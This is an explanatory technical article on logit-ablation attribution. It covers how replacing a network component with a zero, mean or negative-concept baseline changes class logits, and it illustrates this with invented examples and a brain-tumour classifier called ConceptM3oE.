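# Logit-ablation attribution: scoring a concept or pathway by replacing it with a neutral baseline

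## What is measured when part of a network is replaced?

Logit-ablation attribution estimates how much one internal part of a neural network contributes to one of the network's possible answers. A researcher runs the network on an input and records the raw score for that answer, then runs it again on the same input with the part's value replaced by a fixed "neutral" one. The drop in the score is the part's credit. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptM3oE*, define a score of this kind for a classifier that sorts brain tumours from microscope slides. The parts they score represent findings a pathologist would recognise, such as necrosis (dead tissue) or the density of cells. Similar methods have been used for longer in research on language models, and much of the evidence about the method's weaknesses comes from that research.

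### From an image to a logit

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes. A neural network does this with layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the results to the next layer, usually after another simple operation. The weights are set during training. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and it doesn't change the weights.

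At the end of the forward pass, the network outputs one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A logit can be negative, and the logits for an input need not sum to any fixed value.

Take an invented network that sorts photographs into zebras, horses and tigers. Suppose its earlier layers boil each photograph down to two numbers between 0 and 1, one for stripes and one for hooves, and its last layer computes

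- zebra logit = 3 × stripes + 2 × hooves − 1
- horse logit = −2 × stripes + 3 × hooves + 1
- tiger logit = 3 × stripes − 2 × hooves

For a photograph with stripes at 0.9 and hooves at 0.8, the logits are 3.3 for zebra, 1.6 for horse and 1.1 for tiger. Softmax raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which gives 27.1, 5.0 and 3.0, and divides each by their total. The resulting probabilities are 77%, 14% and 9%.

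Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Zebra's logit is 1.7 higher than horse's, so zebra is *e* to the power 1.7, or about 5.5, times as likely as horse. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, which is one reason a single logit can mislead. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of transformers (the networks behind most language models), notes that adding a constant to every logit cannot change which one is largest. Statisticians use "logit" more narrowly, for the logarithm of the odds of one probability, which is related to a network's logits but not the same thing.

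### Overwriting a value

A component is any internal part whose value a researcher can overwrite during a forward pass, such as the stripes number in the zebra network. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives as examples a single neuron, a direction in the space of a layer's values, an attention head (one of the parallel units through which a transformer moves information between positions in a text), and an entire layer. In a concept-based image classifier, the component may be the vector that represents one named concept. It may also be a whole pathway, one of several sub-networks that run side by side and whose predictions the model combines.

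Software runs the layers in order, so the researcher can pause it just after it computes the component, replace the component's value with a different number or vector, and let the run continue. Later computations use the new value, while everything computed before the pause is the same as in an ordinary pass. The weights don't change, so the next photograph goes through an intact network. Li and Janson write $\mathcal{M}_A(x, a)$ for the output of model $\mathcal{M}$ on input $x$ when component $A$ has the value $a$ instead of its natural value $A(x)$.

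This operation is ablation, and the value that goes in is the baseline. (Machine-learning papers also use "baseline" for a rival model, which has nothing to do with it.) With $z_c$ for the logit of class $c$ and $b$ for the baseline, the basic measurement is a subtraction:

$$z_c(x) - z_c(x \text{ with } A \text{ set to } b)$$

Setting stripes to 0 in the example changes the logits to 0.6 for zebra, 3.4 for horse and −1.6 for tiger. The network would now classify the photograph as a horse, with a probability of 94%. The logit before minus the logit after is 2.7 for zebra, −1.8 for horse and 2.7 for tiger. The same ablation yields a separate number for each class, and tiger has the same value as zebra even though its logit is the lowest of the three both before and after.

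A positive difference is usually read as evidence for the class and a negative one as evidence against it, so stripes count for zebra and against horse. Wang and colleagues call these "supporting" and "suppressive" evidence, and their score also weights the difference by the pathway's share in the prediction. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, read the sign the same way in language models, although they measure a gap between the logits of two sets of answers. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, subtract in the opposite order when they ablate layers of a language model, so a layer that supports the model's answer gets a negative value. Anyone comparing papers therefore has to check the order of subtraction.

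A positive difference means only that the class's logit is higher with the component's actual value than with the baseline. Calling this "support" for the class is an interpretation, and it is only as justified as the claim that the baseline is neutral.

### Why there is always a baseline

When a component is "removed" or "knocked out", something must take its place for the network to produce any output. The next layer multiplies a fixed number of incoming values by a matching set of weights, and the multiplication is undefined if one of those values is missing.

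Deleting a component is also a replacement, because it has the same effect as setting the component to zero. Striking the stripes terms from the three formulas above gives logits of 0.6, 3.4 and −1.6, the same as setting stripes to 0. The same holds in a real network. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, switched off attention heads by multiplying each head's output by a mask of 1 or 0. A head with a mask of 0 is still included in the layer's sum, where it adds a vector of zeros.

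There is also no special reason to treat zero as neutral. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, describes it as an arbitrary value for the model, with no reason to expect it to be a resting state. In the zebra network, 0 means "no stripes" only because the example defines it that way. Training could just as well have produced a unit that gives 0.5 for plain-coated animals and 0.9 for striped ones, in which case no photograph would produce 0.

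The measured difference depends on the replacement value. If the stripes number averages 0.3 over a large collection of photographs, and the researcher uses that average instead of 0, the zebra logit falls from 3.3 to 1.5, a difference of 1.8 instead of 2.7. Both figures are correct, but 2.7 is the difference from an animal with no stripes, and 1.8 is the difference from the average of the collection. A reader who knows only that somebody "ablated the stripes" cannot tell which comparison produced the number.

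Li and Janson propose that a network runs "without the component" only if the replacement value carries no information about the current input. This condition is reasonable, and it excludes methods that merely add noise to the component's true value, since the noisy value still depends on the input. But it doesn't determine which replacement to use, because any constant satisfies it, whether 0, 0.3 or 500.

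Ahmad and colleagues gave language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the attribute asserted, and then overwrote single neurons that mattered to the model's verdict. They placed the replacement values on a scale where +1 is the neuron's natural value for the statement in question, −1 is its value for the opposite statement, and 0 is the midpoint, where the neuron no longer separates true from false. Zero ablation and mean ablation each correspond to a point on this scale. In Gemma-2-9B-it, an open model from Google, both points moved from prompt to prompt because they depended on the neuron's values for each pair. A researcher who applies the same ablation to a hundred inputs may therefore remove much of the signal on one and little on another. The finding concerns a few neurons and a true-or-false task in language models, but the arithmetic behind it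 would also apply to an image classifier.

Three baselines matter most for concept-based classifiers. A zero baseline replaces the component with zeros. A mean baseline replaces it with its average value over a reference set of inputs. The third baseline, the negative concept embedding, comes from concept embedding models, which are classifiers that represent each named concept with its own vector. It is the vector that represents the concept's absence. Wang and colleagues mention the mean baseline and the negative concept embedding as examples of a "neutral concept state" and leave the choice between them open.

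### Retraining a network and covering up an image

Most machine-learning papers contain an "ablation study", but this usually differs from the method described here. It tests which parts of a design are worth having. Researchers build a version without the part, train it, and compare its accuracy with the original's. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this with an eight-layer image classifier, training every variant from scratch. The full network's top five guesses left out the right class for 18.1% of validation images. This error rate rose to 22.4% without two large layers near the end, which held most of the weights, and to 50.1% without those two and two of the middle layers. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that overall depth mattered more than any single layer.

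If a network is trained without a component, the remaining layers can learn to do that component's work. Ablating the component during a forward pass gives them no chance to adapt, because their weights were learned with it present, so the two procedures can easily give different results. A trained network's prediction may depend heavily on a component that the architecture doesn't need, since a new network would learn to manage without it.

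The tumour paper uses "ablation" in both senses. Besides the logit-ablation score, Wang and colleagues report an ablation study of separately trained variants. One variant lacks the cell graph, an input that describes how the cells on a slide are arranged. Its average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that gives each tumour class equal weight) was 73.8%, against 76.9% for the corresponding full model. That gap is small compared with the 12 to 15 point spread between test rounds. Even a large gap would only have shown that the cell graph helps in building a good classifier. A pathologist could not learn from it what the cell graph contributed to the diagnosis of one particular slide, which is the sort of question a logit-ablation score is meant for.

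The other closely related method is occlusion, in which the researcher covers part of the image and leaves the network unchanged. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and if the ball in the same picture was still visible, the network's answer became "tennis ball". Occlusion shows which region of an image matters, but much less about what happens inside the network, because covering a patch can change every component at once. A grey square over the zebra's legs might lower both the stripes number and the hooves number, and the researcher could not tell from the logits alone how much each contributed to the result. Ablation inside the network leaves the photograph unchanged and overwrites one chosen value, so it also works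 for a concept such as cell density, which may have no single patch to cover.

Covering part of an image with a grey square still involves choosing a baseline, since the square replaces the original pixels. *Ablation Path Saliency* (Sagemüller and Verdier, 2022) requires a baseline image to be neutral, at least in the sense that it shows nothing of what causes the original's classification. In one example, the baseline for a photograph of a bee is a blurred copy of the photograph.

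### Early history

The history of this method for images begins with Zeiler and Fergus's grey square. Within about a year, others were trying different fillers: *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a 2014 follow-up by Zhou and colleagues that used a patch of random pixels. *Grad-CAM* (2016) includes occlusion maps that already subtract the class score after occlusion from the score before it. A fall in the score is treated as evidence for the class, while a rise may indicate another, confusing class in the picture. Michel and colleagues ablated parts inside the network, in language models. They zeroed attention heads one at a time, without retraining, and found that only 8 of the 96 heads in the encoder of an English-to-French translation model made a statistically significant difference to translation quality. For four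 of those eight, zeroing the head improved the translations, an early sign that a component's contribution can be negative. Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, then applied internal ablation to image classifiers, using it to measure how important each feature map was for a given class. Feature maps are the grids of responses that a network's filters produce across an image. Combining the maps, weighted by importance, gave a coarse picture of the regions behind the prediction. They proposed this as an alternative to gradient-based methods, which estimate importance from how the output responds to very small changes and which had recently been criticized.

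## How is the score computed for one concept in one pathway?

The tumour classifier ConceptM³oE scores a concept, such as necrosis, separately for each slide, pathway and class. With four pathways and four classes, necrosis has sixteen scores on every slide. Wang and colleagues give the formula in an appendix, and its terms come from the steps the model uses to turn a slide into logits.

### From a slide to four pathways

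The model receives each slide as an image cut into small patches and as a cell graph. An encoder turns each into a vector of 256 numbers. The four classes are ependymoma, low-grade and high-grade tumours of the central nervous system, and non-glial tumours. The main dataset has 199 slides from 196 patients at one children's hospital.

Four expert pathways run in parallel, and each receives both vectors. The pathways differ because of their training, in which Wang and colleagues add random noise to one vector at a time and measure how much each pathway's prediction changes.

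- The image pathway's prediction should move with noise in the image vector but not with noise in the graph vector.
- The graph pathway's prediction should do the reverse.
- The redundancy pathway is for evidence present in both inputs, so neither kind of noise should move its prediction.
- The synergy pathway is for evidence that appears only when the two inputs come together, so either kind of noise should move its prediction.

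*I2MoE* (Xin, Yun and colleagues, 2025) introduced this division of labour, but it replaced one input's vector with a random one instead of adding noise. The division is only a training target, and the image pathway still has access to the cell graph, so a score "in the image pathway" may also reflect some graph evidence.

A separate small network gives each pathway a weight, α, for each slide. The four weights are positive and sum to 1. The graph pathway's weight averaged 0.562 on high-grade tumours. The synergy pathway's weight averaged 0.289 on non-glial tumours and 0.08 to 0.15 on the other classes.

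Wang and colleagues describe α as the weight that combines the pathways' predictions. Yu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *PathMoE*, an earlier tumour classifier from an overlapping team, write the combination out. Each pathway produces its own logits, and the model's final logit for a class is the weighted sum

$$z_c = \sum_e \alpha_e\, \ell_{e,c}$$

where $\ell_{e,c}$ is the logit from pathway $e$. In PathMoE the weights come directly from the vectors that describe the whole inputs, not from anything the pathways compute. If ConceptM³oE works the same way, overwriting a concept inside a pathway cannot change α, and α times the change in the pathway's logit is exactly the change in the model's final logit.

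### Two vectors for every concept

The full model has ten concepts. Five describe morphology, meaning what a pathologist can see: cellularity (how densely the cells are packed), pleomorphism (how much they vary in size and shape), mitotic activity (cell division), necrosis, and Rosenthal fibres (protein clumps found in some low-grade tumours). The other five are biomarkers, which laboratories detect with stains and other tests: GFAP, synaptophysin, INI1, H3K27M and ALK1. The model learns to predict the test results from the slide and never receives them as input.

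Each pathway has its own version of every concept. From the pathway's internal vector $z$, the model computes a positive concept embedding $c^+$ for the concept's presence and a negative concept embedding $c^-$ for its absence. Each has 16 numbers. From these two vectors it computes an activation $p$ between 0 and 1, which training pushes towards the concept's label. The vector that goes on to the rest of the pathway is

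$$\hat{c} = p\,c^+ + (1-p)\,c^- + r(z)$$

With $p$ at 1, the first two terms reduce to $c^+$, and with $p$ at 0 they reduce to $c^-$. An ordinary concept embedding model has only these two terms. In *CDE*, for example, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the two-term mixture as the standard form before adapting it to a robot's camera, with one vector for "object in view" and one for "object out of view". The third term, $r(z)$, is a residual with no label of its own, which Wang and colleagues add so that diagnostic information outside the ten named concepts can still reach the output.

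The model computes the morphology concepts first. It then computes each biomarker from $z$ and the five morphology vectors, because pathologists use biomarkers to refine what they see under the microscope. Finally, the pathway's head takes all ten concept vectors (160 numbers) and returns four logits.

### The formula

The logit-ablation score compares two logits from the head of pathway $e$. The first, $\ell_{e,c}$, is its ordinary logit for class $c$. The second, $\ell_{e,c}^{\,k\to b}$, is the logit it gives once the baseline $b$ has taken the place of concept $k$'s vector among the 160 numbers. The score is

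$$S_{e,k,c} = \alpha_e\left(\ell_{e,c} - \ell_{e,c}^{\,k\to b}\right)$$

The bracket is the subtraction described earlier, applied to one pathway's logit. Multiplying by the weight α converts the result to the scale of the final prediction. If the synergy pathway has a weight of 0.1, a fall of 3 in its logit gives a score of 0.3. A fall of only 1 in a pathway with a weight of 0.5 gives a higher score, 0.5.

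Xin and colleagues had already used weighted logits to explain predictions pathway by pathway. In one example, where the model sorts films into genres from a poster and a plot summary, the image and redundancy pathways had positive logits for "animation" and the synergy pathway had a negative one. The weighted total was positive, and the prediction was correct. The logit-ablation score breaks such a total down further, to single concepts.

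If the final logit is the weighted sum above, a concept's four scores for a class add up to the drop in the final logit when the baseline replaces that concept in all four pathways at once. This is true even if the heads are nonlinear, because the pathways are combined only in the sum. The scores of two concepts in the same pathway may not add up this way, because in a nonlinear head the effect of one concept can depend on the other.

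Wang and colleagues describe the neutral state as "fixed across samples", but the model computes $c^-$ from $z$, so it varies from slide to slide. Anyone who implements the score with $c^-$ has to choose between the slide's own $c^-$ and an average over many slides, and the two can give different results.

For charts, Wang and colleagues suggest a normalised version. It sets negative scores to zero, which the plus sign below stands for, and divides each remaining score by their total across the four pathways:

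$$\text{share of pathway } e = \frac{S^{+}_{e,k,c}}{\varepsilon + \sum_{j} S^{+}_{j,k,c}}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The result shows how the supporting evidence from one concept divides among the pathways, but it can be very misleading on its own. Suppose necrosis scores +0.05 in the image pathway, −0.40 in the graph pathway and 0 in the other two. The normalised chart gives the image pathway almost 100%, although necrosis lowers the class's logit by 0.35 overall. The shares also can't be used to rank concepts against one another, because they add up to about 100% whether a concept's total positive score is 0.02 or 5.

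The appendix also defines a pathway evidence profile, which shows where a concept is active:

$$a_{e,k} = \frac{\alpha_e\, p_{e,k}}{\sum_{e'} \alpha_{e'}\, p_{e',k} + \varepsilon}$$

This formula doesn't include the class or the head, so a pathway with a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 0.8 contributes 0.4 to the total whether the concept raises the class's logit, lowers it or has no effect on it. A large share also doesn't mean that the pathway detects the concept well. Wang and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random slide with the finding gets a higher activation than a random slide without it, so 0.5 is chance. For cellularity, mitotic activity and ALK1, the redundancy and synergy pathways reached 0.76 to 0.86, while the image and graph pathways were near or below chance. On high-grade tumours the graph pathway has more than half the total weight on average,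 so it could easily have the largest share of "cellularity" in the profile even though it can't detect it.

### A worked example

A small invented pathway shows how the choice of baseline enters the arithmetic. It has one concept, its vectors have two numbers instead of 16, there is no residual, and $c^+$ and $c^-$ are the same for every input. The head is linear, so it multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results. The values are

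- head weights for the class: $w = (1, -0.5)$
- positive embedding: $c^+ = (2, 1)$
- negative embedding: $c^- = (0.5, 1.5)$
- activation on this input: $p = 0.8$
- pathway weight: $\alpha = 0.5$

The concept's vector is 0.8 × (2, 1) + 0.2 × (0.5, 1.5) = (1.7, 1.1). The head maps this vector to 1 × 1.7 − 0.5 × 1.1 = 1.15, the concept's contribution to the pathway's logit. For the mean baseline, suppose the concept's average activation over the reference set is 0.9.

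| Baseline | Vector put in | Contribution afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 × (1.15 − 0) = 0.575 |
| Negative embedding | (0.5, 1.5) | −0.25 | 0.5 × (1.15 + 0.25) = 0.70 |
| Mean | (1.85, 1.05) | 1.325 | 0.5 × (1.15 − 1.325) = −0.0875 |

All three rows use the same model and input. Under the usual interpretation, two of the scores mean that the concept supports the class, and the other means that it is evidence against the class.

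The sign of the score depends on the baseline. The head gives 1.5 for $c^+$ and −0.25 for $c^-$, a difference of 1.75 in favour of presence. With the negative embedding as the baseline, the score is 0.5 × $p$ × 1.75, which is positive whenever the concept is active. With the mean as the baseline, it is 0.5 × ($p$ − 0.9) × 1.75, which is negative for every input whose activation is below average. Even a high activation of 0.8 gets a negative score, because the mean in this reference set is 0.9. With a zero baseline, the score changes sign at an activation of one seventh, because $c^-$ itself lowers the logit.

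In the normalised chart, the mean-baseline score of −0.0875 would become 0, so the pathway would disappear from the explanation. With either other baseline, it would have a positive share.

### Direct and total effects

When a researcher replaces a morphology concept at the head's input, the biomarker vectors keep their original values, even though the model computed them partly from that concept. In an ordinary forward pass, changing a morphology vector such as necrosis would also change the biomarker vectors, which might change the logit.

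The score is therefore a direct effect, which McGrath and colleagues define as the change in the output when every other unit keeps its value. The total effect also includes the changes in later components. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) defines the indirect effect as the difference between the total and direct effects. Research on language models commonly measures direct and total effects, sometimes in the same paper. For example, *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) rescales a component's direct contribution to the logits in one procedure and sets the component's output to zero in another. Setting the output to zero also removes the component's influence on all later layers.

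Suppose the concept in the worked example is necrosis, and the pathway also contains the biomarker H3K27M, which adds 0.9 to the logit. With the negative embedding as the baseline, the direct score for necrosis is still 0.70. If the model recomputed H3K27M after necrosis was replaced and H3K27M's contribution fell to 0.3, the total effect would be 0.5 × (1.4 + 0.6) = 1.0. If that contribution rose to 2.5, the total effect would be 0.5 × (1.4 − 1.6) = −0.1, which has the opposite sign to the direct score.

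There is some reason to expect a sizeable indirect effect in ConceptM³oE. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, pleomorphism and mitotic activity had the strongest influence on the H3K27M vector, and H3K27M had the largest attribution of any biomarker for high-grade tumours. A direct score for pleomorphism omits its effect through H3K27M. Biomarkers have no such indirect effect, because the model computes each one independently and only the head comes after them.

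Studies of other networks show no general rule for how much the two effects differ. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) compared them for 45 components of Chinchilla, a large language model, on multiple-choice questions. The total effect followed the direct effect "only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. One attention head had a large total effect that came mostly through later heads.

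*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) found much less mediation through the four later attention heads it tested. The study zeroed one attention head while freezing those four at their original outputs, which blocked any effect through them. On the data most affected by dust, freezing removed only 3% of the ablation's effect, and the confidence interval included zero. Freezing four control heads changed the effect by a similar amount in the other direction (−4%), so the 3% may mean very little. Other routes, such as the layers between the attention heads, remained open. A simple, comparable test in ConceptM³oE would be to replace a morphology concept once with the biomarkers frozen and once with them recomputed, and report both numbers.

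A researcher would first have to determine which head the model has, because Wang and colleagues' paper describes two arrangements. In the main text, a pathway's head receives the morphology and biomarker vectors together. In Appendix E, a first head turns the morphology vectors into four class logits, softmax turns those into probabilities, and the final head receives the four probabilities and the biomarker vectors. The final head's input then contains no necrosis vector to replace. If the four probabilities and the biomarkers stay fixed, every morphology concept has exactly zero direct effect on the final logit. To get a useful score, the researcher would have to let the change pass through the first head, or measure the first head's logit instead of the final one.

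### The residual goes with the concept

The formula replaces the whole vector $\hat{c}$, and the residual $r(z)$ is part of it. With a linear head and $c^-$ as the baseline, the score becomes

$$\alpha\left[\,p\; w\cdot(c^+ - c^-) \;+\; w\cdot r(z)\right]$$

The first term depends on the named concept's activation. The second, the residual, is whatever else the pathway encodes in the same 16 numbers. If the residual in the worked example were (0.6, −0.4), it would add 0.8 to the logit, and the score would rise from 0.70 to 1.10. More than a third of the score for "necrosis" would then come from a term that training never tied to necrosis. A residual of (−1, 1) would lower the score to −0.05, with the activation and both embeddings unchanged. A mean baseline partly solves this problem because the average vector includes the average residual, so only the difference between the slide's residual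 and that average affects the score.

To score the concept alone, a researcher could replace the mixture and leave the residual in place, though Wang and colleagues give a different formula. They also trained versions of the model with no residual. Without it, the average F1 score rose from 75.2% to 77.3% in a version with only morphology concepts and fell from 76.9% to 73.6% in the two-level version. Both changes are small compared with the spread of 11 to 13 points between test rounds, and the versions without a residual also used a different training recipe. On this evidence, the residual may not be worth the trouble it causes for attribution.

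### What the paper reports instead

Wang and colleagues define the logit-ablation score but report no values for it. Their charts instead show attributions computed as the absolute value of gradient × input. They note that this method doesn't measure what would happen if a concept were absent, and they leave concept-removal experiments to future work.

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes as one of its inputs changes. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use the example of two investments whose future value is 1.05 times the first amount plus 10 times the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar does far more in the second. But for somebody with $1,000 in the first and $50 in the second, gradient × input gives $1,050 and $500, which is what each investment contributes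 to the total. Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to a concept's 16 numbers and take the absolute value of the sum:

$$\phi = \left|\sum_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial \hat{c}_i}\,\hat{c}_i\right|$$

Here $y$ is the logit in question. For a linear head, the gradient with respect to each number is its weight, so the sum is $w\cdot\hat{c}$. Setting the concept's vector to zero lowers the logit by the same amount, so gradient × input equals the zero-baseline score as long as it keeps its sign. In the worked example, both methods give 1.15 before the pathway weight is applied and 0.575 after. The paper's settings list a single predictor layer. If that layer is the head and has no nonlinear step, the two scores are exactly equal for the biomarker vectors that enter it.

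*Back to the Baseline* (2025) examines the deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked parts of an input first and records how quickly the model's score falls. For a linear model, the test favours gradient × input and occlusion when the removed parts are set to zero, but other methods do best when those parts are replaced with random noise. A deletion test with zeros would therefore tend to confirm Wang and colleagues' attributions partly because their method implicitly uses the same baseline.

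Gradient × input and zero replacement give different scores when the head is nonlinear. Suppose the worked example's head subtracted 1 from its result and returned 0 whenever the answer was negative. It would output 0.15 for this input. Gradient × input would still be 1.15, because small changes to the input would still have their full effect on the output, but setting the concept to zero would lower the output by only 0.15. Ancona and colleagues show that zero replacement equals the input times its average gradient on the way from zero to its actual value. In this example, the gradient is zero for most of the way. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) describes the same difference using a Taylor expansion, in which gradient × input is the first-order term and zero replacement also includes the higher-order terms.

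A more basic problem is that the absolute value hides whether a concept raises or lowers the logit. If the head's weights in the worked example were (−1, 0.5), the concept would lower the logit by 1.15 instead of raising it, but the reported attribution would be the same. For this reason, Ancona and colleagues excluded saliency maps, a popular gradient method that also takes absolute values, from their comparison. Averaging makes the problem worse because Wang and colleagues take the absolute value on each slide before they average over a class. A concept that adds 1 on half the slides and subtracts 1 on the other half therefore has an average attribution of 1, even though its average effect is zero.

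Wang and colleagues still interpret the scores as if they showed direction. In the redundancy pathway, the largest biomarker attributions for low-grade tumours are 2.58 for ALK1 and 2.44 for H3K27M, which they take to mean that the absence of high-grade markers confirms a low grade. That may be correct, but the 2.58 could equally come from an ALK1 vector that lowers the low-grade logit. They also describe the small attributions for Rosenthal fibres, 0.16 for high-grade tumours and 0.10 for non-glial ones, as learned "negative evidence". A small absolute value means the concept barely affects the logit in either direction. Strong evidence against a class would appear as a large negative number, which this method cannot produce.

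Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, carry out the removal step for text classifiers that detect emotions and toxic comments. They multiply a concept's value by its weight for the class and by the weight of its layer, which gives a direct score with a zero baseline. They keep the sign when they look for supporting evidence and use absolute values only to rank total influence. They then set the highest-ranked concepts to zero, rerun the head, and compare the drop in the class's probability with the drop from zeroing the same number of random concepts. The score is exact when the layer weights stay fixed, but in their model these weights depend on the concepts, so zeroing a concept also changes the weights and the measured change in the logit can differ from the score.

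## What do a zero baseline and a mean baseline each measure?

A component's value on one input is the sum of two parts: its average over some set of inputs, and the amount by which this input differs from that average. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, use this split for attention heads in language models. Leaving out their indices for head and position, it is

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

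The average μ is the same for every input, so only the deviation δ(x) carries information about the current one. A zero baseline removes both μ and δ(x), while a mean baseline removes only δ(x).

Suppose a unit's value always lies between 9 and 11 and averages 10, and the next layer's bias (a constant learned in training) subtracts 10 from it. The result lies between −1 and 1. Replacing the unit's value with its average changes the result by at most 1, but replacing it with 0 changes the result by 9 to 11. Almost all of that larger change comes from removing the constant 10 that the bias normally cancels. The network depends on that constant, so the zero-baseline score isn't wrong, but it reflects very little of what the unit detected in this input.

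Park and colleagues zeroed small groups of attention heads in models trained to reason at length. In one small model, zeroing the heads linked to trivia questions reduced the scores on all four maths and science benchmarks to 0. Losing μ, δ(x) or both could have caused the collapse, and zero ablation alone can't separate the two effects. They therefore treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads when the alternative is removing them completely.

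### The linear case

If the head of a pathway is linear, a concept's vector $v$ adds $w \cdot v$ to the pathway's logit, where $w$ holds the head's weights for the class. With baseline $b$ and pathway weight α, the score is

$$S = \alpha\, w\cdot(v - b)$$

With a zero baseline, this is the weight times the value, which Ancona and colleagues derive for linear models in general. Switching from baseline $b_1$ to $b_2$ adds $\alpha\, w\cdot(b_1 - b_2)$ to the concept's score. This shift doesn't depend on $v$, so for a given $\alpha$ it is the same for every input.

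In the zebra network from the first section, the zebra logit weights stripes by 3 and hooves by 2, and the photograph had stripes at 0.9 and hooves at 0.8. With a zero baseline, stripes score 2.7 and hooves 1.6. If the baseline is instead the mean over a collection of zebras and tigers, where stripes average 0.7 and hooves 0.4, stripes score 0.6 and hooves 0.8. Hooves are now the more important concept, because the stripes score fell by 2.1 and the hooves score by only 0.8. A second photograph with stripes at 0.5 would have a stripes score of 1.5 with the zero baseline and −0.6 with the mean, which is 1.2 below the first photograph in both cases. Changing the baseline can therefore reorder the concepts within one photograph, but it doesn't reorder the photographs for one concept.

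In ConceptM³oE, α varies from slide to slide, so the shift does too, and this can change the order of the slides. Suppose a concept contributes 2 to the logit on one slide, where α is 0.5, and 4 on another, where α is 0.2. The zero-baseline scores are 1.0 and 0.8. If the concept's average contribution is 1.5, the mean-baseline scores are 0.25 and 0.5, so the second slide now scores higher.

With a linear head and a constant α, a concept's signed mean-baseline scores average exactly zero over the reference set, because deviations from a mean cancel. This average therefore can't show how important the concept is. The average over one class is still useful because it shows how much the concept's contribution in that class differs from its overall average.

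For a concept embedding model, the formula becomes simpler if the two embeddings $c^+$ and $c^-$ are the same for every input and there is no residual. The concept's vector is then $p\,c^+ + (1-p)\,c^-$, and its average has the same form with the average activation $\bar p$ in place of $p$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$S_{\text{mean}} = \alpha\,(p - \bar p)\; w\cdot(c^+ - c^-)$$

The last factor is how much more the head adds to the class logit for the concept's presence than for its absence. When this factor is positive, a below-average activation gives a negative score, as in the worked example. Suppose high cellularity supports a class and is common among the tumours in the reference set. A slide with clearly high cellularity, but slightly less than average, would get a negative score for that class. A pathologist might take this as evidence against the class, when it only means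 the slide has slightly less of the supporting evidence than average.

The formula is only an approximation for ConceptM³oE, where Wang and colleagues compute both embeddings separately for each slide. Two slides with the same activation can therefore have different mean-baseline scores, and a slide with exactly average activation can have a nonzero score.

### Zero as a neutral value

Zero became the standard baseline in work on network inputs, usually as a black image or an input of zeros. Ancona and colleagues (2017) call it the "canonical choice" and give one possible justification. If a network has no biases and its nonlinear steps all turn 0 into 0, an input of zeros makes every later value zero, including the logits, so softmax gives all classes equal probability. They add that the logits are often near zero even in networks with biases, and conclude that the choice is reasonable,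 although arbitrary.

This argument concerns an input that is zero everywhere. A logit-ablation score sets one concept's vector to zero and leaves the others at their natural values, and the argument doesn't show that this mixture is neutral. Zero may also be a valid value, as Ancona and colleagues acknowledge, and the network can't distinguish a real zero from a placeholder for something missing. A similar problem arises in their experiments with handwritten digits, where they scaled the images so that the background was −1 and the pen strokes were 1. A zero pixel is then mid-grey, so "removing" a background pixel changes it by as much as removing a pixel of ink.

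*Circuit Breaking* (2023), which removes connections between components inside a network, warns that zero can be so unusual a value for a component that it sends a strong signal to whatever comes next. In a transformer, this can make an irrelevant component look important, because all the components add their outputs to a shared running total that later layers read. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing a component with no role in the task can still push this total off-distribution, into a state that normal inputs don't produce, and so disturb later components that do matter. A mean baseline makes this much less likely because the component still adds its usual constant part.

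*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that replacing a unit's output with zero was significantly less damaging than replacing it with the mean in convolutional image classifiers. One plausible reason is that units in such networks often output exactly 0, because a common nonlinear step, ReLU, replaces every negative number with 0. If a unit outputs 0 on most images and a large value on a few, zero is normal for that unit, but it may never output its mean.

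There is little reason to expect a zero vector to be typical in ConceptM³oE. The training objective rewards correct diagnoses, correct concept activations and the intended division of labour between pathways, none of which directly pushes a concept's vector towards zero when the concept is absent. The model also passes both embeddings through LeakyReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. Ignoring the residual, most of a concept's 16 numbers are therefore likely to be positive or only slightly negative, with zero near the edge of their range. Wang and colleagues also designed the negative embedding to carry its own evidence, so that the relative absence of a finding can inform the diagnosis. A zero baseline removes that evidence as well as the evidence for presence.

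### A classifier in which zero means absent

A classifier can be trained so that a zero vector does stand for an absent concept. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model called CCW-Net, which adds two parts to an existing network without changing its weights. An encoder turns the network's last internal layer into one vector per concept, and a head predicts the output from these vectors alone.

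The encoder ends with a "squash" function, which keeps a vector's direction and changes its length $L$ to $L^2/(1+L^2)$. A length of 0.1 becomes about 0.01, and 10 becomes about 0.99. Training pushes the squashed length towards 0 for absent concepts and towards 1 for present ones. The head is a small attention layer that multiplies each concept's vector by learned matrices, weights the results by concept, and adds them up. These steps have no biases, so a zero vector adds nothing to the sum.

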